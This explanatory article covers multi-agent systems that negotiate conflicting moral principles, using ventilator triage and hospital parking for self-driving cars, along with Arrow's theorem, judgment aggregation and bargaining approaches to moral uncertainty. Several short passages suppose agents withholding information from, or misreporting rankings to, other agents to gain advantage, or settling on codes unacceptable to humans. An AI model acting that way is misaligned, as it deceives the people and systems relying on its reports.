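# Multi-agent systems that negotiate conflicting moral principles in healthcare triage and autonomous vehicles

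## What does it mean for ethical agents to negotiate?

Some machines have to make choices that people would call moral, such as which of two patients to treat first or which of two cars should give way. One way to build such a machine is to pick a moral theory and program it in. Another is multi-agent negotiation, in which designers write several software agents, each representing the values of a different person, organisation or moral theory, and the agents bargain, argue or debate until they reach a decision. Computer scientists have worked on such designs since about 2015. Their usual examples include hospitals, service robots and self-driving cars.

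Suppose a hospital has one ventilator left and two patients, Ana and Ben, who will both die without it. Ana was healthy until last week and has a 70 percent chance of recovering on the ventilator. Ben has been ill since childhood and has a 50 percent chance. Respectable moral positions can lead to different decisions about who should get it. A doctor who wants to save as many lives as possible gives it to Ana, while a doctor who thinks both patients deserve the same chance tosses a coin. Someone who believes that medicine owes most to the people who have had the least might choose Ben, and someone who believes in first come, first served chooses whoever arrived first.

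*Don't You Agree with My Ethics? Let's Negotiate!* (Memon, Scoccia and colleagues, 2023) describes a smaller conflict of the same kind and sketches a software architecture for settling it. Two self-driving cars, each carrying a passenger with an emergency, compete for the nearest parking space at a hospital. If each car's job is to serve its own passenger, both should try to take the space. If the greater need comes first, somebody has to compare the two emergencies. And if one passenger thinks elderly people should go first while the other favours parents with small children, they can agree on every fact and still disagree about who gets the space. This conflict is harder to settle than the ventilator case in one respect, because no single doctor is in charge and neither car can decide for both.

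### Principles that point different ways

Utilitarians choose whatever produces the largest total benefit. If Ana and Ben would gain equally from surviving, Ana gets the ventilator, because 0.7 is more than 0.5. *Utilitarianism and the pandemic* (Savulescu, Persson and Wilkinson, 2020) defended this view for Covid-19. It argued that "there are no egalitarians in a pandemic," since a health system cannot treat everyone equally and may lose a great many lives if it ignores consequences. *Ethical heuristics for pandemic allocation of ventilators across hospitals* notes that people who reject utilitarianism often accept the narrower principle of saving the greater number. But that agreement does not extend to cases with one person on each side. The article quotes the philosopher Frances Kamm, who treats such cases as ties that a coin toss can resolve.

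Egalitarians hold that it is bad in itself for some people to be worse off than others. Taken alone, this view favours letting both Ana and Ben die over giving one of them the ventilator, because they would then be perfectly equal. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection, and Sandman, Liliemark and colleagues (2024), in *Is a larger patient benefit always better in healthcare priority setting?*, say that very few people, if any, hold the strict view today. Most egalitarians count equality as one good alongside welfare. In triage, which means deciding who gets care first when there is not enough for everyone, concern for equality tends to take the form of a waiting list or an equal chance of getting care.

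Maximin, which philosophers associate with John Rawls, is the rule of choosing the option in which the worst-off person does best. Applying it to outcomes doesn't settle whether Ana or Ben should get the ventilator, because whoever misses out dies. We can get an exact answer if we apply it to their chances of survival instead. A fair coin gives Ana a 35 percent chance and Ben 25 percent. A lottery weighted seven to five in Ben's favour gives each of them about 29 percent, and no other lottery gives the person with the worse odds a better chance.

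Prioritarians add up benefits as utilitarians do, but give a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is. If Ben's years of illness make him the worse off, he should get the ventilator if his survival is given more than 1.4 times the weight of Ana's. The source of that weight is disputed, and it can affect which patients get priority. Sandman and colleagues compare one patient whose health would rise from 0.1 to 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, with two patients who would each rise from 0.1 to 0.5 for the same total cost. The gains total 0.8 either way, so a utilitarian is indifferent. If the weight falls steadily from 1 for the first tenth of the scale to 0.1 for the last, the single large gain is worth 0.44 and the two smaller ones are worth 0.60 together.

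Duty-based ethics, or deontology, judges an act by the rules, rights and obligations that apply to it. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022) write in *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems* that, on this view, whether an act is permissible depends on the character of the act, regardless of the value it produces. A doctor might follow a rule against taking a ventilator away from someone who is already using it, even to save a patient with a better chance of survival.

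Official guidelines on scarce medical resources draw on several of these views, along with the idea of rewarding people who are useful to society, according to *One and done?*, an article on repeated access to such resources.

The law often settles part of the question before agents negotiate. Researchers in this field borrow the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between hard ethics, the binding rules that law, regulation and safety requirements impose, and soft ethics, the moral preferences that people may follow within those rules. In the car park, traffic law is hard ethics, and the passengers' views about whose emergency matters more are soft ethics. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Autili, Memon and colleagues, 2026) argues that machines should negotiate only over soft ethics, because several defensible choices may remain there and regulation alone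 cannot pick one.

### Three designs

In this literature, an agent is a physical or virtual entity that perceives part of its surroundings, acts, communicates with other agents and pursues goals without constant outside control. A stakeholder agent is a software agent that represents the values of one party, such as a patient, a hospital or a passenger, or of one moral theory. In *New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems*, Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues (2020) use "principal" only for a stakeholder who also makes decisions in the system. In their example of a hospital transferring a patient, the nurse and the physician are principals and the patient generally is not.

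Designers have arranged such agents in three main ways. One is a council inside a single machine. In Jiminy, each of a machine's stakeholders has an agent in a kind of moral council, and the agents settle conflicts by exchanging arguments. Reichert, Memon and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots*, built a simpler version for a robot that guides people around a shopping mall. The robot is taking Alice, who has a small child and is in a hurry, to a bathroom when Bob, who is elderly, asks the way to the pharmacy. Each user has a profile that ranks, from 1 to 5, how much precedence various kinds of people should get, and the robot adds up the ranks that apply. Alice's profile scores her claim 7 and Bob's 2, and Bob's profile also gives Alice the higher score, 8 to 4. The robot plays both sides in turn, presenting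 one fact about a user at a time. A side accepts once its own profile scores the other user's claim above its own user's claim. Bob's side accepts as soon as the robot mentions Alice's child, because his profile gives 5 for having a small child and 4 for being elderly. In simulation the robot responded within 1.5 seconds.

Reichert and colleagues call this negotiation, and it does have offers and counteroffers, but nobody gives anything up. The procedure checks whether one user's values already favour the other user. If both profiles favour their owners, every offer fails and the robot uses a built-in rule such as first come, first served.

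The car park case instead requires separate machines that each act for a different user. *RobEthiChor* (Memon, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) put software of this type on real robots and had pairs of them negotiate over a shared resource. The moral calculation is much the same as in the mall, but the incentives differ. Reichert's robot has access to both users' data, whereas a car that acts for one passenger has to rely on the other car's report of how ill the other passenger is, and may have reasons to withhold information about its own. *Dealing with ethical conflicts in autonomous agents and multi-agent systems* (Belloni, Berger and colleagues, 2015) raised this problem with the example of a scheduling assistant that has to find a meeting time with other people's assistants, while its user wants it to hide the reason for a busy afternoon from one of them.

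In the most recent arrangement, the agents are language models. A designer instructs each model to speak for a patient, a regulator or a moral theory, and the models then discuss the case in ordinary prose. This is far easier to set up than ranks or formal rules, but harder to inspect, because nobody can tell from the instruction "reason as a utilitarian" what a particular model will do.

### Bargaining, argumentation, debate and voting

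"Negotiation" covers procedures that can give different answers in the same case. The two cars can bargain without persuading each other of anything. Each scores the possible deals and compares them with the fallback, the rule that applies if they fail to agree. In Memon and colleagues' proposal for the car park, the fallback is to apply hard ethics alone. A deal has to leave both cars better off than the fallback would. For instance, one passenger might get the near space and the other might be the first to stop at the entrance.

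In argumentation, the cars' agents exchange reasons. One agent argues that its passenger arrived first, the other replies that an emergency overrides order of arrival, and the first may then attack that reply. A formal rule determines which reasons remain undefeated, and the decision follows from them. The scores used in bargaining may play no part.

In a debate, the participants, usually language models, argue in ordinary language, and a judge or the participants themselves decide who had the better case. No formal rule determines which arguments are accepted, so a bad argument can win because it is well worded.

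Voting is a form of aggregation and requires no exchange between agents. Each agent submits a ranking or a ballot, and a fixed rule turns the ballots into a result. Some designs have agents debate before they vote. Voting is little help when two cars need the same space, because the vote is tied at one each. With more voters and more options, voting is limited by Arrow's theorem, which proves that no rule for combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions at once.

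### From one machine's ethics to ethics by agreement

Machine ethics tries to give machines ethical principles or a procedure for resolving dilemmas. At first, a designer chose a moral theory and programmed it into one machine. Much of the field's work still concerns a single agent alone in its environment, as Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin (2023) observe in *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Agent Ethically-Aligned Behaviours*.

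In ETHICAA, an early French research project on ethics and autonomous agents, Belloni and colleagues listed four places where ethical conflicts can arise: inside one agent, between an agent and the principles of the system it belongs to, between an agent and a human operator or user, and among several agents. In one of their cases, a medical monitor detects risky behaviour in a patient who has told it to respect his privacy, and it must decide whether to warn the physician. They thought there was no right way to manage such conflicts, and suggested that an agent might delay the decision, hand it to someone else, drop a goal or look for more information.

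However, the project's agents did not bargain. Chaput and colleagues describe one that holds several ethical principles in order of priority. It discards the actions that fail the highest principle, then applies the next, until one action remains. It can also judge other agents' behaviour by its own ethical standards. In a later project report, *Models for ethical autonomous agents* (2017), Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues added the aim that agents should build a collective ethics and arbitrate between it and their own. A strict priority order lets a lower principle break ties but never allows a compromise on a higher one for its sake, and such compromises are a large part of what negotiation is supposed to add.

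Nallur and Collier (2019) made the most direct case for agreement in *Ethics by Agreement in Multi-agent Software Systems*. They argued that responsibility is often spread over several actors. An elder-care home may have several robots with different roles, and cars from different companies have to share a road. Each machine has only part of the information, so even if every one acts morally by its own standards, the combined result may be unacceptable. A designer would have to foresee every interaction to prevent this. They proposed instead that agents play long series of games with one another, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and suggest rules of behaviour that the others can accept or reject. The rules that last, and that most agents come to hold, would be the ethics of that society of agents. Murukannaiah and colleagues similarly held that "ethics is inherently a multiagent concern",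 but they proposed negotiating at an earlier stage, with stakeholders exchanging offers over the specification of the whole system, including its norms.

The point about shared responsibility seems right, but it shows only that somebody has to coordinate the machines, not that they have to negotiate. A traffic light, for example, coordinates cars without any exchange between them. Nallur and Collier themselves accept that a designer's rules may be good enough where ethicists agree and the interactions are well known.

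The more serious weakness is that agreement between agents does not make an outcome right. The two cars could agree on a plan that suits both passengers but leaves a third patient, who has no agent in the negotiation, stuck behind them. The stronger negotiator may also get its way. Nallur and Collier acknowledge that negotiating strength would affect the result, and that their agents might settle on a stable code of conduct that is "not palatable to human beings". They suggest using a grammar to rule out certain codes in advance, but somebody has to write that grammar, so the designer's ethics still limits what the agents may agree to.

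A better defence of negotiation is that it may be fairer to the people concerned. Woodgate (2025) points out in *Ethical Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* that reasonable people disagree about morality, and that a machine with a single moral doctrine may impose it on people who reject it. Negotiation could give those people some say, which is worth having even if it cannot show that the decision is correct.

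Woodgate has also tested whether agents do better with more than one principle. She and Ajmeri had earlier found 21 ethical principles in use in computer science, and different principles can recommend different actions in the same situation. In simulations of berry harvesting, societies of agents that combined several principles were fairer and more sustainable than societies whose agents followed only one. In a related study, societies of agents that learned with maximin had higher welfare and more cooperative norms than societies without it. This is some evidence for combining principles, at least when agents are sharing berries, but we can learn little from it about negotiation because each agent combined the principles in its own decision-making.

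All of these systems are research prototypes, experiments or proposals. RobEthiChor has run on real robots, but only in experiments, and the mall robot is simulated. Memon and colleagues had not yet built their car-park architecture when they described it, and Nallur and Collier reported no results. In February 2026 Autili and colleagues still called ethical negotiation by machines in operation "a key missing capability".

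## Why is it hard to combine several moral views into one decision?

Voting can fail to combine several moral views into one decision, even with only three voters. Suppose a third patient, Carla, also needs the hospital's last ventilator. She has been ill for several years and has a 40 percent chance of recovering. She arrived first, followed by Ana and then Ben. The hospital uses three stakeholder agents. The first ranks patients by their chance of survival, so its order is Ana, Ben, Carla. The second puts whoever has been ill longest first, so its order is Ben, Carla, Ana. The third ranks patients by order of arrival, so its order is Carla, Ana, Ben.

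The agents now vote on two patients at a time. Ana beats Ben by two votes to one because the first and third agents rank her higher. Ben beats Carla with the votes of the first and second agents, and Carla beats Ana with the votes of the second and third. Whichever patient gets the ventilator, two of the three agents would rather have given it to the same other patient. Each agent's own ranking is consistent, but combining the rankings by majority vote produces a cycle, a paradox the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785.

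The hospital could force a result by holding two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining patient. But if the first vote is between Ana and Ben, Ana wins and then loses to Carla. If it is between Ben and Carla, Ben wins and then loses to Ana. If it is between Carla and Ana, Carla wins and then loses to Ben. The patient left out of the first vote always gets the ventilator, so whoever chooses the order of the votes can decide who gets it.

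### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that the problem goes well beyond majority voting. Arrow considered rules that take one ranking of the options from each person, with ties allowed, and turn these into a result for the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the result in its standard modern form. If there are three or more options and a finite number of people, no rule meets all of these conditions:

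- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everybody strictly prefers one option to another, the group ranking puts it higher too.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of any two options depends only on how each person ranks those two. If everyone compares x and y the same way in two situations, the group must do so as well.
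- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences the group ranking always follows, whatever the others prefer.

The first condition is demanding because the rule must handle every possible combination of rankings. Three patients can be ranked in 13 ways if ties are allowed, so three agents can produce 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 combinations. Arrow included this condition because people choose a rule before they know what everyone will prefer. Majority voting on pairs fails the second condition, as the cycle shows, but meets the other four.

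The economist Amartya Sen proved that weak Pareto, combined with an unrestricted domain, conflicts with giving each person a private sphere in which their own preference decides. Arrow had earlier thought that nobody could object to weak Pareto except on "a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want". Sen's result might matter to a hospital that wants to respect patients' autonomy.

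Independence is the hardest condition to defend. It requires a rule comparing Ana with Ben to ignore how each agent ranks Carla. This would make sense if Carla were in another country, but she is waiting for the same ventilator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar objection from Gerry Mackie about the 2000 US presidential election. Voters' views of Abraham Lincoln are irrelevant to whether they preferred Gore to Bush, but the condition also excludes their views of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot.

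A "dictator" in Arrow's sense is a participant who is always on the winning side, whether or not they have any power over the others. If two of the three agents on a panel run on the same language model and always agree, both are dictators by this definition, even though each has only one vote.

### Voting on reasons

Agents might also vote on the reasons for a decision. Suppose the hospital's rule is that a patient gets the ventilator if and only if she needs it and would survive with it. Three agents judge one patient's case as follows.

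| | Needs the ventilator | Would survive with it | Give it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | yes | yes | yes |
| Second agent | yes | no | no |
| Third agent | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Every agent has applied the rule correctly, yet a majority accepts each condition and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The patient gets the ventilator if the hospital counts votes on the two conditions and draws the conclusion from them, but not if it counts votes on the conclusion itself. Legal scholars noticed this pattern in courts with several judges and named it the doctrinal paradox. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) discusses an example in which three judges decide whether there was a valid contract, whether the defendant broke it, and therefore whether the defendant is liable.

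With three conditions, majority votes on each condition can even support a decision that every member of the group opposes. List and Pettit imagine three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They should do so if the danger is serious, the device works and they can bear the loss. Each employee rejects a different one of these conditions, so each condition passes by two to one, but all three oppose the purchase. In triage, agents that voted on each condition separately could give the ventilator to a patient whom every agent would refuse.

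List and Pettit proved a general theorem about such cases. It applies to groups of at least two people who judge at least two separate propositions, P and Q, along with "P and Q" and its denial. Each person's judgments are complete (for each proposition, the person accepts either it or its denial), consistent, and deductively closed (the person also accepts whatever follows from them). No rule can guarantee that the group's judgments have these three properties while meeting three further conditions. The rule must work for every possible combination of such individual judgments. It must be anonymous, so that swapping people around makes no difference. And it must be systematic, which means that the group's judgment on each proposition depends only on people's judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition. Their companion paper, *Aggregating sets of judgments: two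 impossibility results compared*, explains that this theorem and Arrow's are related, but that neither is a trivial corollary of the other.

The easiest condition to give up is probably systematicity. The hospital can let agents vote only on the conditions and derive the rest. Somebody then has to decide which propositions are the starting points, and List and Pettit note that "one individual's conclusion may be another's premise". The hospital could instead require a large majority. For k propositions, counting a proposition and its denial as one, a threshold of more than (k − 1)/k guarantees that the group's judgments are consistent. With the three questions in the table, the threshold is more than two thirds, so all three agents would have to agree, and they would reach no judgment on any of the questions.

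### Scores on different scales

Rankings and yes-or-no votes leave out how much is at stake. An agent that rates Ana's claim slightly above Ben's casts the same vote as one that treats passing over Ana as a grave wrong. Asking agents for scores instead could capture this difference.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, develop this idea for a person who doesn't know which moral theory is right. The person gives each theory a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Each theory gives each option a score for its choiceworthiness, meaning the strength of the reasons for choosing it. The expected choiceworthiness of an option is the sum, over all the theories, of credence times score:

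EC(option) = C₁ × CW₁(option) + C₂ × CW₂(option) + …

MacAskill and colleagues argue that a person who is unsure which moral view is right should choose the option with the highest expected value. They defend this by analogy with uncertainty about facts, where expected value is the standard method. Someone deciding whether to eat chicken may not know whether she is unsure about what chickens can experience or about which experiences matter morally, and it would be odd if she had to find out before she could decide.

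The method can also recommend a compromise that no single theory would choose. In one of their cases, Susan is unsure whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters. Two of her options are each permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other, while a third is slightly wrong on both. The third looks like the best choice, although she is certain it is wrong.

All of this depends on the theories using the same scale. The next table uses scores from *Moral Uncertainty* for three options under two theories, each with a credence of 0.5. The last three columns give the expected choiceworthiness with the original scores, then with the second theory's scores divided by 10 and by 100.

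| Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | As given | Theory 2 ÷ 10 | Theory 2 ÷ 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Y | 9 | 90 | 49.5 | 9 | 4.95 |
| Z | 0 | 100 | 50 | 5 | 0.5 |

Z wins with the original scores, Y wins when the second theory's scores are divided by 10, and X wins when they are divided by 100. But dividing the scores doesn't change the theory, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't make anything warmer. Z is still its best option, and Y is still nine tenths of the way from X to Z. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) points out the same danger for software that learns from rewards. If one theory's rewards are in "utils" and another's in "micro-utils", the second gets far too much influence.

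MacAskill and colleagues show that agreement between two theories on a case doesn't fix an exchange rate between them. Utilitarians and prioritarians agree, for instance, that saving two people in identical circumstances is twice as good as saving one. But suppose the value of a life is its length in years for a utilitarian and the square root of its length for a prioritarian, and a drug would give someone nine more years. For a person aged 16, the drug is worth 9 units to the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 unit to the prioritarian. For a person aged 64, it is still worth 9 units to the utilitarian, but √73 − √64, or about half a unit, to the prioritarian. The exchange rate nearly doubles, and neither theory determines which patient should be used to set it.

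Some theories may only rank actions, without providing scores to multiply by the credence. MacAskill and colleagues think that Kant's ethics ranks murder as worse than lying, and lying as worse than failing to help someone in need, but does not imply that either gap is larger.

### Giving each theory an equal say

Some philosophers conclude that a person should follow the moral theory she finds most likely instead of combining several. But her decision can then depend heavily on how finely she divides the theories. In an example from *Moral Uncertainty*, Tracy has a credence of 2 percent in utilitarianism and 98 percent in prioritarianism, but she is unsure how much extra weight the worse off should get. If she counts 98 versions of prioritarianism at 1 percent each, utilitarianism becomes the most likely single theory, and she has to act on a view she is almost certain is false.

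MacAskill and colleagues prefer to treat the theories as voters, each weighted by its credence. When theories give scores but have no common scale, they recommend variance normalisation, which rescales each theory's scores to be equally spread out across the options and then adds them up as before. Spread is usually measured by the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. In the table above, it is about 4.5 for the first theory and 45 for the second, so the method shrinks the second theory's scores by a factor of ten relative to the first, and Y wins.

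The argument for this method is that it gives each theory equal influence. A theory that scores every option the same has no influence on the choice, and the further its scores are from equal, the more influence it has. The standard deviation measures that distance. The philosopher Ted Lockhart earlier suggested a simpler method, which gives every theory the same highest and lowest score. MacAskill and colleagues object that this favours theories that sort all acts into permitted and forbidden. Suppose Sophie has 99 percent credence in a utilitarian theory whose worst possible outcome is ten billion people living in agony, and 1 percent in an absolutist theory that forbids lying. Lockhart's method gives a single lie the same score on the absolutist theory as that outcome gets on the utilitarian one, so it implies that she shouldn't lie to a murderer at the door, even to save her family.

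However, giving theories equal influence is a procedural rule that doesn't measure how much is at stake under each one. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively favour rescaling based only on the options at hand, which gives a theory on which the choice is trivial as much influence as one on which it is a matter of life and death. They reply that if two theories can't be compared, there is no fact about which of them has more at stake.

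For theories that only rank options, they recommend the Borda rule. Each theory gives an option one point for every option it ranks lower, and those points are weighted by the theory's credence. Suppose the hospital gives its first two agents a weight of 0.3 each and the third, which goes by order of arrival, 0.4. Carla scores 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.1. Ana scores 1.0 and Ben 0.9, so the cycle is replaced by a single ranking with Carla first, and she gets the ventilator.

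The rule violates independence, because the order of two patients can depend on where agents rank a third. If an agent that ranks Ana above Ben moves Ben below Carla, Ben loses a point and may fall behind Ana in the total, though no agent has changed how it ranks Ana against Ben. The result can also change when a patient leaves. If Ana moves to another hospital, the first two agents both put Ben above Carla, so Ben wins by 0.6 to 0.4 and Carla loses the ventilator. MacAskill and colleagues discuss a hiring decision with the same numbers and tentatively accept the result. Part of their defence is that moral theories cannot lie about their rankings to exploit the rule, but agents that act for people can.

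The Borda rule's result also depends on how one counts the options. In another of their cases, a runaway train will kill five people unless Sophie diverts it onto a track where it will kill one, or pushes a large man in front of it. With her credences, diverting the train scores 50 and doing nothing scores 40. But if the switch can move either left or right, and she counts these as two options, doing nothing scores 60 and each way of diverting the train scores 50. They solve this by giving every option a size, which is divided when the option is split, but somebody has to decide on the sizes.

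Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, objects that the Borda rule seems to implicitly turn rankings into scores. This seems right, since the rule treats every step in a ranking as equally large. Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, makes the more damaging objection that following one's favourite theory can, over a sequence of choices, lead to a result that is worse in expected moral value according to every theory one takes seriously. He says the Borda rule and variance normalisation have the same problem, because they too avoid comparing value across theories. This problem matters for a triage system that makes hundreds of decisions in a row.

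In *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023) trained one language model on examples about utilitarianism, a second on duties and a third on virtues. They divided each model's scores by their standard deviation and added them with equal weights, because philosophers in a large survey had split about evenly between the three approaches. The combined verdicts agreed to some extent with common-sense morality, but they can only be as good as the scores behind them. The virtue score, for example, was the positive or negative tone of the character trait that the model rated most fitting, and the utilitarian examples came from crowdworkers who had rated only one person's well-being, not that of everyone affected.

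### Other ways around the theorems

Besides dropping independence, a group can escape Arrow's theorem by restricting the domain, because some combinations of rankings never lead to cycles. Suppose three agents must decide whether to hold back zero, two or four ventilators for patients who arrive later. The first wants to hold back as few as possible, the second as many as possible, and the third prefers two, then four, then zero. Each agent has a favourite point on a single scale and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that if an odd number of voters have such "single-peaked" preferences, majority voting never produces a cycle and the middle voter's favourite wins, which here is two ventilators. List and Pettit describe a similar condition for judgments. If people can stand in a line so that, on every proposition, those who accept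 it are all on one side of those who reject it, the majority agrees with the person in the middle.

This only helps when the agents disagree along a single dimension. The agents rank Ana, Ben and Carla by three different criteria, and no ordering of the patients along a line makes all three rankings single-peaked. Black's result also requires an odd number of voters, so it gives no guarantee when there are only two.

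A third way to avoid impossibility is to collect comparable information from the agents. Sen showed that an impossibility result still holds if their scores can't be compared between agents. If the scores are comparable, a hospital can add them up, as a utilitarian would, or focus on the worst-off person, as Rawls would. But someone has to decide how to convert one agent's scores to another's scale.

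A less demanding option is to use grades. Each agent could grade each patient's claim as very strong, strong, moderate or weak, and the hospital could then rank patients by their middle grade. With an odd number of agents, this method satisfies versions of all Arrow's conditions adapted to grades. But the agents need to mean the same thing by "strong". If each uses a private threshold, the grades contain no more information than rankings do, and a close relative of Arrow's theorem applies. The mall robot in the previous section avoids this problem because it never compares Alice's numbers with Bob's.

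The last option is to stop requiring a complete ranking. Peter Eckersley argued for this in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019). Most machine-learning systems pursue an objective function, which gives every outcome a single score and so ranks them all. Eckersley drew on theorems from population ethics, which studies how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people. Many people think, for instance, that adding people with good lives doesn't make the world worse, and that raising total welfare while making it more equal makes the world better. A series of such steps can lead from a small, very happy population to an enormous one whose members have lives barely worth living, which most people think is worse. No ranking can respect all of these intuitions. Eckersley concluded that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives, such as medical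 decision support or autonomous weapons, should not have an objective function in the strict mathematical sense.

Eckersley proposed uncertain objectives instead. One version is a partial ranking, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. Another is a set of complete rankings with a probability for each. He showed that the impossibility theorems then become "uncertainty theorems", which set a minimum on how uncertain the system must be. For example, if three principles cannot all be satisfied together, every complete ranking violates at least one of them. The probabilities of violating each principle therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one principle has a probability of a third or more of being violated.

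This is a good reason for a machine to treat its answer as uncertain, and perhaps to hand the case to a doctor. But the doctor would still have to decide which patient gets the ventilator, with no guidance on how to choose.

### What the theorems mean for negotiation

Negotiation may still work despite Arrow's theorem, which concerns rules that turn every possible combination of rankings into a group ranking. Two cars in a hospital car park only need to find one deal that suits both passengers. They don't have to rank every other arrangement or use a method that would work for passengers with very different values. The theorem shows only that each rule fails for some combinations of rankings, and many real disagreements may not be among them. Agents that bargain or argue can also use information that Arrow's framework leaves out, such as scores, reasons and newly discovered options.

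The philosopher Susan Hurley gave another reason to doubt that the theorem applies when the voters are moral values. A person can change her mind about Ana and Ben, but a moral criterion can rank two given options only one way, so the rule for combining criteria doesn't have to handle every possible ranking. This is a fair point, but it doesn't remove the cycle among Ana, Ben and Carla, which can arise from a single set of rankings. It also doesn't apply when the agents represent people.

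Letting the agents talk doesn't remove the problem either. If the hospital's three agents exchange reasons but none changes its ranking, majority voting still produces a cycle. When the agents' moves depend only on their rankings, the whole conversation is another rule for turning rankings into a result, so it must break one of Arrow's conditions if it is used to rank three or more patients. The violation may be hard to notice, for example if the conversation favours the agent that makes the first proposal.

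Talking helps if it changes the rankings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several political theorists have argued that deliberation can bring people's preferences closer to being single-peaked, even when they still disagree, and Christian List and colleagues found evidence in 2013 that it sometimes does. This evidence is about people, though, and an agent with a fixed table of priorities can't be persuaded unless its designer has given it a way to revise them.

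Competition between agents also causes problems. In Ecoffet and Lehman's Nash voting, each moral theory has a learning agent that spends a limited budget of votes over a series of decisions to get as much of what the theory values as it can. Ecoffet and Lehman found that agents may put their whole budget on their favourite option even if they only slightly prefer it. As a result, the method can't choose an option that is no agent's favourite, even when it looks like the best compromise. Raising the stakes for one theory doesn't increase its influence either. They also tested variance normalisation, which avoids these flaws by computing the votes directly from each theory's scores, but they found that irrelevant options could more easily change its decisions.

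Bargaining theory also considers how well each side would do under the fallback. The best-known solution, the Nash product, uses this information to avoid needing a common scale. But its ranking of two deals can change when the fallback changes, so it violates Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives. The online post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that any method of putting scores on a common footing must depend on irrelevant alternatives if it satisfies Pareto and has no dictator.

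## How can conflicting moral views strike a bargain?

Suppose a person is 90 percent sure that she ought to do whatever is best for herself, and 10 percent sure that she ought to maximise everyone's happiness. If she follows the likelier view, she will never give anything to charity. Nick Bostrom (2009) suggested in *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* that the two views could make a deal. She would give part of her income to research on preventing human extinction, which matters enormously on the utilitarian view, and otherwise live selfishly.

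Bostrom's model, which he developed with Toby Ord, is an imaginary parliament. Each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to a person's credence in it. The delegates bargain for one another's support on various issues and then vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. A party with 51 of 100 delegates could win every vote without bargaining, so Bostrom has the delegates act as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes. This gives even a large party a reason to bargain with small ones. The parliament still always takes the option with the most votes, so chance never decides what the person does.

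*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) works out the idea in more detail. Its delegates can trade a vote on one issue for a vote on another, or propose new options that several parties could accept. In the main example, Kira is choosing dinner and is unsure which of four moral views is right.

| View | Credence | Pork pie | Linguine with clams | Lentil curry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
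| Only human welfare counts | 40% | permissible | wrong | wrong |
| Vertebrates' welfare counts too | 30% | wrong | permissible | wrong |
| All animals' welfare counts | 10% | wrong | wrong | permissible |
| Nobody may eat pork | 20% | wrong | permissible | permissible |

If Kira follows her favourite theory, she orders the pork pie. If she picks the option most likely to be permissible, she orders the linguine, which has a 50 percent chance of being permissible. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would probably choose the curry, although only 30 of its 100 delegates consider it permissible. Sixty delegates have a strong reason to bargain against the pie and ten against the clams, while nobody minds the curry very much.

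The model's weakness is that it doesn't determine what the delegates would offer one another, and a programmer needs something more exact. Newberry and Ord concede that specifying it fully may be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government.

### The Nash product

The mathematician John Nash published a formula for bargaining between people in 1950. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, applied it to moral theories, leaving out the voting. Each theory i gives an option a score uᵢ and gives the fallback a score dᵢ, and the person has credence pᵢ in the theory. Among the options that leave no theory below its fallback score, the solution is the one that maximises

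(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂ × …

Suppose two stakeholder agents must agree on a hospital's ventilator policy. The first wants to save as many lives as possible, and the second wants to favour patients who have been ill the longest. Policy X allocates ventilators by chance of survival, and Policy Z allocates them by length of illness. Policy Y allocates them by chance of survival but reserves some for people with long illnesses. If the agents fail to agree, the ventilators stand idle, which both agents score at 0. The agents have equal weights, so we can leave out the exponents without changing how the policies rank.

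| Policy | First agent | Second agent | Sum | Product | Sum, second × 10 | Product, second × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 1 | 11 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| Y | 6 | 4 | 10 | 24 | 46 | 240 |
| Z | 1 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 81 | 80 |

Adding the scores picks X, while multiplying them picks Y. If the second agent multiplies all its scores by ten, the sum switches to Z, but the product still picks Y because every product grows by the same factor. Bargaining avoids the problem of comparing scores across theories because only proportional changes matter. Moving from Y to X multiplies the first agent's gain by about 1.7 but divides the second agent's gain by 4, so the product falls.

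The outcome also depends on the credence given to each theory. Y wins if the first agent's weight is between about 0.28 and 0.73, X wins above that range, and Z wins below it. Replacing one agent of weight 0.5 with two identical agents of weight 0.25 doesn't change the result, because their exponents add up in the product. Splitting a theory in this way can change the result if we instead follow our favourite theory, as the earlier case of Tracy and her 98 versions of prioritarianism showed.

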